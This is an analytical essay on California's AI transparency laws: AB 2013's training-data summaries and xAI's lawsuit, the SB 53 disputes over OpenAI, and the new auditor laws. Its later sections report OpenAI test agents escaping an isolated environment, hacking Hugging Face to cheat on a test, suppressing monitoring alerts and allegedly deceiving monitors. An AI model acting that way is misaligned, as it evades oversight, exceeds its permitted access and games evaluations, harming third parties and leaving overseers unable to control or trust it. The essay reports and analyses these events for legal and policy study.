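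The firm must post the summary on its website before the chatbot becomes available to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 defines a substantial modification, as an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, which can include retraining and fine-tuning. The law also applies retroactively to systems released since 1 January 2022. The June 2024 draft would have let developers of these older systems rely on whatever information was reasonably available to them, but the final text does not.

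The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
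8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers without individual identities;
9. whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
10. the period of collection, and whether it continues;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data that imitates real data.

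Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer those in a few words. The list is open-ended because the statute introduces it with "including, but not limited to". Training includes testing and validation, so the data a developer uses to check its system also counts as training data.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and systems built for national security or defence that are available only to a federal entity.

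AB 2013 has no penalty clause. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices, including breaches of other statutes. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the summary requirement. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to comply and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial for a large developer if a missing summary counts as one violation, but a court might count more.

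### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted summaries by the deadline, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers every system the company offers in under 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the topics one by one. The law firm Goodwin found in its review, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any datasets. The table compares the two documents, taking Anthropic's answers from Goodwin's account and Johnston's critical essay, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

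| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Public web content gathered by a general-purpose crawler, commercial data from third parties, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data may be under copyright; some is in the public domain | Some data may be under third-party rights; some is in the public domain |
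| Personal information | May be present; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | "Incidentally" present in data from the internet |
| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 and continues; first use in 2021 | Collection dates for public data are in each model's card; other collection is continuous |

xAI posted a summary too, despite its lawsuit. It names similarly broad groups of sources, including the public internet and material from third parties, as Popular AI reports. Johnston considered the xAI and OpenAI summaries about as vague as Anthropic's, and thought Anthropic's might even be the best of them.

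He also argued that Anthropic's fell short of the law. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If "billions" meant five billion, Anthropic would be claiming to have used one three-thousandth as much, which nobody believes. The word is defensible only because a trillion is also a thousand billions, and on that reading it gives no useful range. Anthropic's answer on dates sends readers to the model cards, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He found no dates of first use in either place. (He also suspected, on the strength of an AI-text detector, that Claude had written the document, which would matter less if the answers were good.)

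The answers on copyright are evasive. The statute requires developers to disclose "whether" their datasets include protected material, and both companies answered that theirs may. Anthropic knew that its datasets did, and litigation, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had already exposed its use of pirated books. Johnston noted that Anthropic's summary doesn't mention those books or its project of buying and scanning printed ones, though Anthropic might classify the scanned books as data from third parties.

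An illustrator can't find out from any of these summaries whether Grok trained on her drawings. A hospital can't learn how much medical literature a model was trained on, and a researcher can't learn whether the developer removed instructions for making weapons. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who defend the law in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), recall that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator. The researchers found it by examining the dataset itself, and a summary like the one now on OpenAI's website would not have helped them.

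The companies can evidently say more, because they do so in Europe. OpenAI's European document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers one model, whereas its California page covers all its systems together.

### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in a federal court in California on 29 December 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To obtain one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal heard the request on 23 February 2026 and refused it on 4 March. Some reports give the date as 5 March, including Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) was already quoting the order on the 4th.

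xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Courts treat trade secrets as property, and publication destroys them. In its request for the injunction, xAI described its datasets as "highly valuable — and kept secret", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and only those who need the data know where it is. The complaint explained how disclosure would hurt. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly go and acquire it (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* summarizes the passage).

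That is a plausible account of competition between AI companies, since a rival wouldn't need the data itself and the name of a good source might save it months of searching. But Bernal found that xAI had described the industry in general and said little about itself. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but he said xAI had not shown that it had an unusual dataset, process or even dataset size that the summary would expose. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he added that if the law later took property, xAI could sue for compensation through a procedure called inverse condemnation.

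The word "summary" also weakens xAI's case. LawAI gives the example of a company with a new method for filtering data, which could disclose that it filters its data, as the ninth topic requires, without revealing the method. xAI has itself published a California summary without any obvious damage. In July 2026 it also published its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* for the European Union, so the information in that document is no longer secret in California. The document puts the model's text data above 10 trillion tokens, and Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that it reports all six of the European template's categories of sources.

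xAI's claim may be stronger for older systems. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the government could publish it, but might have one over data it submitted under a promise of secrecy. Developers releasing models today know about AB 2013, but those that released models in 2022 didn't, and Mondaq suggests that this could help xAI as the case develops. AB 2013 also has no provision for protecting trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them. If California demanded a list of datasets by name, xAI would have a much stronger case.

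### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. If a law compels speech on matters of opinion or public debate, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to that interest.

Commercial speech gets less First Amendment protection, and two Supreme Court cases set the usual tests. Under the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson* (1980), the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary. The test from *Zauderer* (1985) is easier for the state to meet. That case concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The Court held that a state may require a business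 to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Judges still disagree about how far this test applies beyond misleading advertisements.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that California was trying to expose data that the state considered biased, and so to influence the views that Grok expresses. Bernal's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes at length, rejects this reading. The phrase about biased data that xAI relied on came from the California Labor Federation, and nothing in the statute regulates what a model may say. Bernal was right about the phrase, but xAI had more to work with than that. The Senate committee's analysis also says,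 in its own words, that transparency helps "identify and mitigate biases". Still, helping customers to notice a bias is a long way from ordering a company to remove it.

Bernal therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they give customers information about a product they may use. Someone choosing a model for medical questions might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on medical data. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, though he was tempted to use *Zauderer*, because he thought the Supreme Court had seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. (Mondaq mistakenly reports that he applied *Zauderer*.) xAI doubted that consumers would find the information useful, and Bernal replied that this "strains credulity".

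He left open whether the law was constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" and that evidence might yet establish that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. The published summaries are fairly good evidence that consumers get little from them, since nobody could choose between ChatGPT and Claude for medical questions from what OpenAI and Anthropic posted. California could answer that the companies should have written more, but the more detail it demands, the stronger the trade-secret claim becomes. The state has to defend a level of detail that helps customers without helping competitors, and the statute never specifies one.

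xAI's most helpful precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. X Corp., the social media company that xAI now owns, had challenged a state law known as AB 587. It required large platforms to report to the Attorney General whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and upheld the reports. The Ninth Circuit reversed him. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company reveal its opinion on what counts as hate speech or disinformation, and it concluded that they would probably fail strict scrutiny.

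AB 2013 looks different. The number of tokens in a dataset and the date it was first used are facts that few people would call political opinions. Explaining how data serves a system's purpose involves some judgement, and whether a work is under copyright can be a legal question, but neither is close to asking a company for its views on extremism.

### Vagueness

xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too vague to follow. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state must give people fair notice of what it requires. AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point". A developer could answer the question about sources with "the internet" or with a list of ten thousand websites, and the text doesn't settle which is right. The open-ended list adds to the uncertainty, as the trade group Chamber of Progress had warned in 2024.

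Bernal was not persuaded. The phrase "high-level summary" might be unclear alone, but a precise list of topics follows it. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble. Ninth Circuit precedent upholds some laws that list no factors, so an incomplete list was unlikely to invalidate the statute. The statute refers in some places to data used to "train" a system and in others to data used in its "development", and Bernal deferred that problem until he had more evidence of how the industry uses these terms.

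The summaries give some support to xAI's argument that the statute is vague. Mondaq describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as compliant, while Johnston thinks Anthropic's misses several explicit requirements. Such disagreement among informed readers gives developers reason to be unsure. But vague wording does not explain some of the shortcomings, such as leaving out the date of first use, which the statute plainly requires.

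### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the district court paused its own proceedings. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the company called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom". xAI again asked for strict scrutiny, and argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", in a brief that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. It added that xAI had still not identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

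Several outside groups supported the state, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often opposes government interference with speech. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about products helps people make their own decisions, so courts should review laws requiring its disclosure leniently unless they unduly burden the speaker.

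Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They also had doubts about California's position, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

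The question was fair, because if any fact that might interest a customer is commercial speech, a state could require a developer to publish its staff's salaries or its electricity bills. The usual answer is that the legal tests limit what a state can require. Under *Central Hudson* a law can't be more extensive than necessary, and under *Zauderer* it can't be unduly burdensome. This answer is harder to give for AB 2013, because the words "but not limited to" appear to let the Attorney General add to the twelve topics the law lists. California could weaken the objection by committing to enforce only those twelve.

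Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Even if xAI won completely at this stage, it would get only a temporary order covering one company, and the constitutional questions would then return to Bernal.

### Whether SB 53's reports are easier to attack

Much of what SB 53 requires developers to publish is at least as factual as what AB 2013 requires. A developer can hardly object on grounds of conscience to publishing a release date or a list of supported languages. SB 53's four summaries about catastrophic risk are more open to challenge.

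A challenger would first argue that the summaries involve judgement. Anthropic's rating of the risk from unintended model behaviour as "low", for example, is an opinion about the future that other experts could dispute. The state also chose the subject, so a developer whose leaders consider AI catastrophes far-fetched must still discuss its models in terms of "catastrophic risk", as the statute defines it. The Ninth Circuit objected to something similar in *X Corp.*, where platforms had to describe their policies in categories that the state had selected. Few customers choose a chatbot based on whether it could help make a nerve agent, so the summaries are also harder to present as information for buyers.

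Another Ninth Circuit case suggests that judges notice this difference. California has two climate disclosure laws, SB 253, which covers corporate climate data, and SB 261, which covers climate-related financial risk. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes how the court suspended SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered an appeal, but let SB 253 proceed. This is weak evidence, because the order was temporary and the court has since ruled in favour of climate disclosure.

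California would have good replies. SB 53 does not tell a developer what to conclude, so a company can report that it considers the risk negligible. The company reports facts when it discloses whether it ran a test, what the model scored and whether outsiders took part. In *X Corp.*, the state made companies take positions on some of the most divisive subjects in American politics, whereas reporting a model's score on a biology test does not require a political position. SB 53's redaction rule also makes its burden lighter than AB 2013's.

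The state also has stronger reasons for the law, since preventing the deaths of more than 50 people matters more than helping customers choose software. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, that aim would count as a compelling interest. California would then have to show that published summaries help prevent such deaths and that a narrower law, such as one requiring a confidential report to the state, would not work as well. The second point would probably be harder to show, because publication helps only if outsiders can examine the evidence, and short summaries with few figures give them little to examine.

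## The first disputes over compliance in California

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned a coding model and the meaning of one requirement in OpenAI's own safety policy. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out on their own. The front page of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

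### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. This rating meant that OpenAI considered the model capable enough to help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if its use was automated or scaled up. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

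The framework requires safeguards meant to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. Cybersecurity risk is presumably relevant because a model able to break into other people's computers might also break through its developer's controls. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

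The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which makes a large developer's framework binding. The law did not specify the safeguards in dispute, so any legal duty to apply them came from OpenAI's promise to do so.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the promise. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work for a long time without human help. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It admitted to Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. It also said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

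The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model has high cyber capability. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Both sides agree that OpenAI had put the model in the high category, so OpenAI complied only if the framework contains the autonomy condition and the model did not meet it.

The words "in conjunction with" come from the system card, but SB 53 binds OpenAI to the framework. A developer's later explanation is some evidence of what it intended but can't settle what the text meant when people first read it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

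If a court did find OpenAI's framework ambiguous, it would have to decide whether to read it against OpenAI, as judges often read unclear contracts against the party that drafted them, or narrowly in OpenAI's favor, as they sometimes read rules that carry penalties. SB 53 has no instructions on how to read a framework, which is unusual because a company writes it for itself and the state then enforces it. If courts gave developers the benefit of every doubt, vague drafting would become the easiest way for developers to protect themselves against the law.

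OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before it released the model, since developers may revise their frameworks. The Midas Project argues that it should have done so even if the old wording was unclear, and Calvin made a similar complaint. Putting the explanation in the system card was lawful if it only restated an existing rule. If it materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish it as a modification of the framework and give its reasons.

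The claim about autonomy is harder to assess. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which test something easier to measure that should indicate autonomy. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But the company also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous task completion. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, because leading a benchmark means only that a model did better than its competitors.

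Much then depends on what a developer must do when it can't tell whether its model has autonomy. A cautious rule would require the safeguards unless tests showed that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI went ahead without them because the tests had not shown that the model had it. These two rules are very different when the tests are imperfect, and a state lawyer would need to find one or the other in the text of the framework.

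SB 53's ban on false statements could matter too, since OpenAI has publicly claimed to be in compliance. Unclear wording in its framework would help OpenAI claim the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. But that exemption covers what a company says, and it does not obviously excuse a company that leaves out a safeguard because it misread its framework in good faith.

The Midas Project had no power to demand records from OpenAI. It could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the system card, which gave the model's classification and the company's reasons for not applying the safeguards. According to the expert report behind SB 53, publication was supposed to work roughly this way. But OpenAI had written both the framework and the account of how it applied it, and part of its evidence on autonomy was the opinion of its own staff, which readers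 of the system card cannot check.

The Midas Project could not take the matter to court, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. A representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office may be acquiring the expertise to judge such claims. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

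Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law may now require even less of OpenAI, because the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 now covers its legal duties. A critic making the same accusation today would probably have to show that OpenAI had departed from that document, and a broken promise in the Preparedness Framework would count only if the newer document contained the same promise.

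### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had taken part in the attack. A month later, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the incident had fallen outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four parts of its definition of such an incident depend on kinds of harm that nobody has reported in this case, although an autonomous attack on another company seems at first sight to qualify.

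| Kind of critical safety incident | How the July attack compares | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury | The agents sought data from Hugging Face; there are no reports that anyone was hurt | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but there are no reports of mass casualties or of $1 billion in property damage | No |
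| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents; there are no reports that anyone was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got past OpenAI's controls; whether they deceived OpenAI, and how much the attack reveals about catastrophic risk, are open to argument | Arguable |

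The attack meets much of the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but it did too little damage to meet the rest. The gap is even clearer for loss of control, which is exactly what happened, but which the statute covers only if someone dies or is injured. Digital attacks seldom injure anyone directly, so this part of the definition will not cover most of them.

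The state's best argument is that OpenAI's models were deceptive. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, which summarizes OpenAI's preliminary report, the models got online by exploiting an unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages. They then used other flaws and login credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that would let them cheat on the test. A developer could fairly object that exploiting a server flaw overcomes a control without deceiving anyone. But the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The developer's objection fails if the models did this during the escape.

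The exclusion for tests probably would not protect OpenAI either, because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack inside an isolated environment, not trying to provoke them into deceiving their developer. OpenAI has a better argument that stealing data to cheat on a test is very different from killing more than 50 people, and so does not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the company weakened that argument by describing the attack as evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Politico's conclusion is therefore well founded for three parts of the definition and doubtful for the part on deception.

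A later event fits that part better. According to the Associated Press's report on the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Suppressing an alert comes close to deceiving the staff who would have seen it. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, whose annual account of incidents will not name companies.

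The narrow definition matters most for events that no outsider notices. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Hugging Face detected the July attack, and OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents as losses of control if nobody was hurt.

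The transparency reports that SB 53 requires would not have filled the gap. A developer must publish one only when it deploys a model to third parties, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an August 2026 announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. But OpenAI was testing the model and had not released it in SB 53's sense, so it did not have to publish a report on it.

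In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be broadened. According to Constantin, it wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behavior that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. Constantin says OpenAI is the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

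Constantin also presents this as a reversal by a company that had once fought SB 53. OpenAI's position did change considerably, but Diario TI describes the company's earlier stance more carefully. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom to ask for state rules that matched federal and international ones and to warn about fragmented regulation, but the letter did not mention SB 53.

OpenAI's proposed definition would plainly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would extend it to some near misses. If the state is correct that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks, a duty to monitor would also address that failure. But the definition covers only threats to third parties. The state alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. That break-in would count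 as an incident only if it also threatened someone else's data, even though agents with such access may be best placed to defeat every other safeguard. OpenAI's separate proposal on internal controls might reduce the chance of such a break-in.

### The state's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it experimented with models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept the experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on software code databases, public information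 websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which legislators expected the state to use to enforce AB 2013. It also cites a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53's sections of the Business and Professions Code. SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law against breaches of other statutes, possibly including SB 53.

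There is little sign that California's suit against OpenAI relies on SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims and, under the Unfair Competition Law, mentions misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems. The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the suit, and neither does Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The penalty sought also suggests that the suit rests on other law. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is the Unfair Competition Law's figure, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

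None of these reports explains why Bonta relied on the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53. The choice is surprising because he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 was written to make that kind of failure illegal. A likely explanation is that SB 53 covers only the policies in a developer's published framework, and only statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework. Bonta would have to connect each broken policy to the framework and each misleading assurance to a risk of mass death or enormous damage, and also deal with the good-faith exemption. He doesn't have to do any of this under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading claims to customers on any subject.

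The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants to force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. These orders would matter far more than the fines. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be much larger if the court also counted each misleading statement.

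The nuisance claim is the legally riskier of the two. According to IBTimes UK, a public nuisance in California must affect a community or a considerable number of people, whereas the known victims are particular companies, websites and government bodies. The state argues that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that developers discover what dangerous models can do by testing them, which the safety laws encourage. But the state objects to how OpenAI tested, and an environment that was actually isolated would have served the same purpose.

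Much of the dispute is about records. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times (IBTimes UK reports October). The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The suit gives the Attorney General another way to get the records, because a party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order the other side to produce documents.

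OpenAI disputes that it hides information. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He promised that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. His point holds for the July attack, about which OpenAI has published far more than SB 53 required. But the complaint about records also concerns other incidents, so publishing reports on that attack doesn't answer it.

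Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. This may be a good reason to investigate them too, but it is a weak defence for OpenAI, because a company usually cannot excuse a nuisance by pointing out that its competitors did the same.

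Some of the state's public claims also go further than its evidence. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta describing the July attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest there were 80 cyberattacks. IBTimes UK points out that the figure refers to losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 attacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

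### Other action under SB 53

Johnson, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times mention no earlier penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 in their reports on the November suit, although a first case under the law would have been an obvious thing to mention. The Associated Press mentions suits by at least eight other states, but these concern harm to ChatGPT users. The Midas Project's allegation has led to no publicly known penalty.

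Bonta's office will not confirm or deny an investigation, so one could still be under way without the public's knowledge. At a conference in September, he said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The article does not identify the laws involved.

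## California's plans for independent checks on the reports

The Attorney General usually investigates after something has gone wrong. Before that, readers of a transparency report must trust a developer that chose its own tests and earns money from the model.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, takes its title from the motto of the expert report behind the law. So far, California has relied on developers' reports more than it has checked them.

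On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for independent checks on the reports. SB 813 lets the state accredit private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois has made audits compulsory.

### AB 1405: who may audit, and what the audit report contains

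AB 1405 regulates audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably qualify. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may offer, sell or conduct these audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee, which considered an earlier version in 2025, said the register would be useful if the state later made audits compulsory.

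To register, auditors mostly have to disclose information. According to Mondaq, they submit their contact details, certifications, services, working procedures and a list of the laws they audit against. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Each audit report must contain:

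- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results and supporting documentation;
- measures to correct any deficiencies;
- a description of whether the company followed its own internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit;
- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed AB 1405.

The description of whether the company followed its own standards could help most with SB 53. The Midas Project had access only to published documents when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, but an auditor could examine the company's records. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, so critics might never see the findings. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so the state could at least demand that evidence later.

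Auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board are exempt from some of the rules on independence and reporting.

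The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars this only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore accept a job there soon after the audit ends. Even without an improper offer, the prospect of a well-paid job could make an auditor reluctant to write a harsh report.

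### SB 813: accredited auditors and legal liability

Auditors can go beyond registration by applying to become independent verification organizations. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the detailed criteria to the Government Operations Agency. The agency must at least consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. These organizations may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

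The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization for reasons such as poor cybersecurity or misleading statements in its application or audit reports. The cybersecurity ground is sensible because an unreleased model could also be stolen from an outside assessor with access to it.

Applicants propose their own tests and methods. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The final law has no such commission, so two accredited organizations could assess the same model differently and reach different conclusions. SB 53's reports are already hard to compare. Each organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance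 and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any model.

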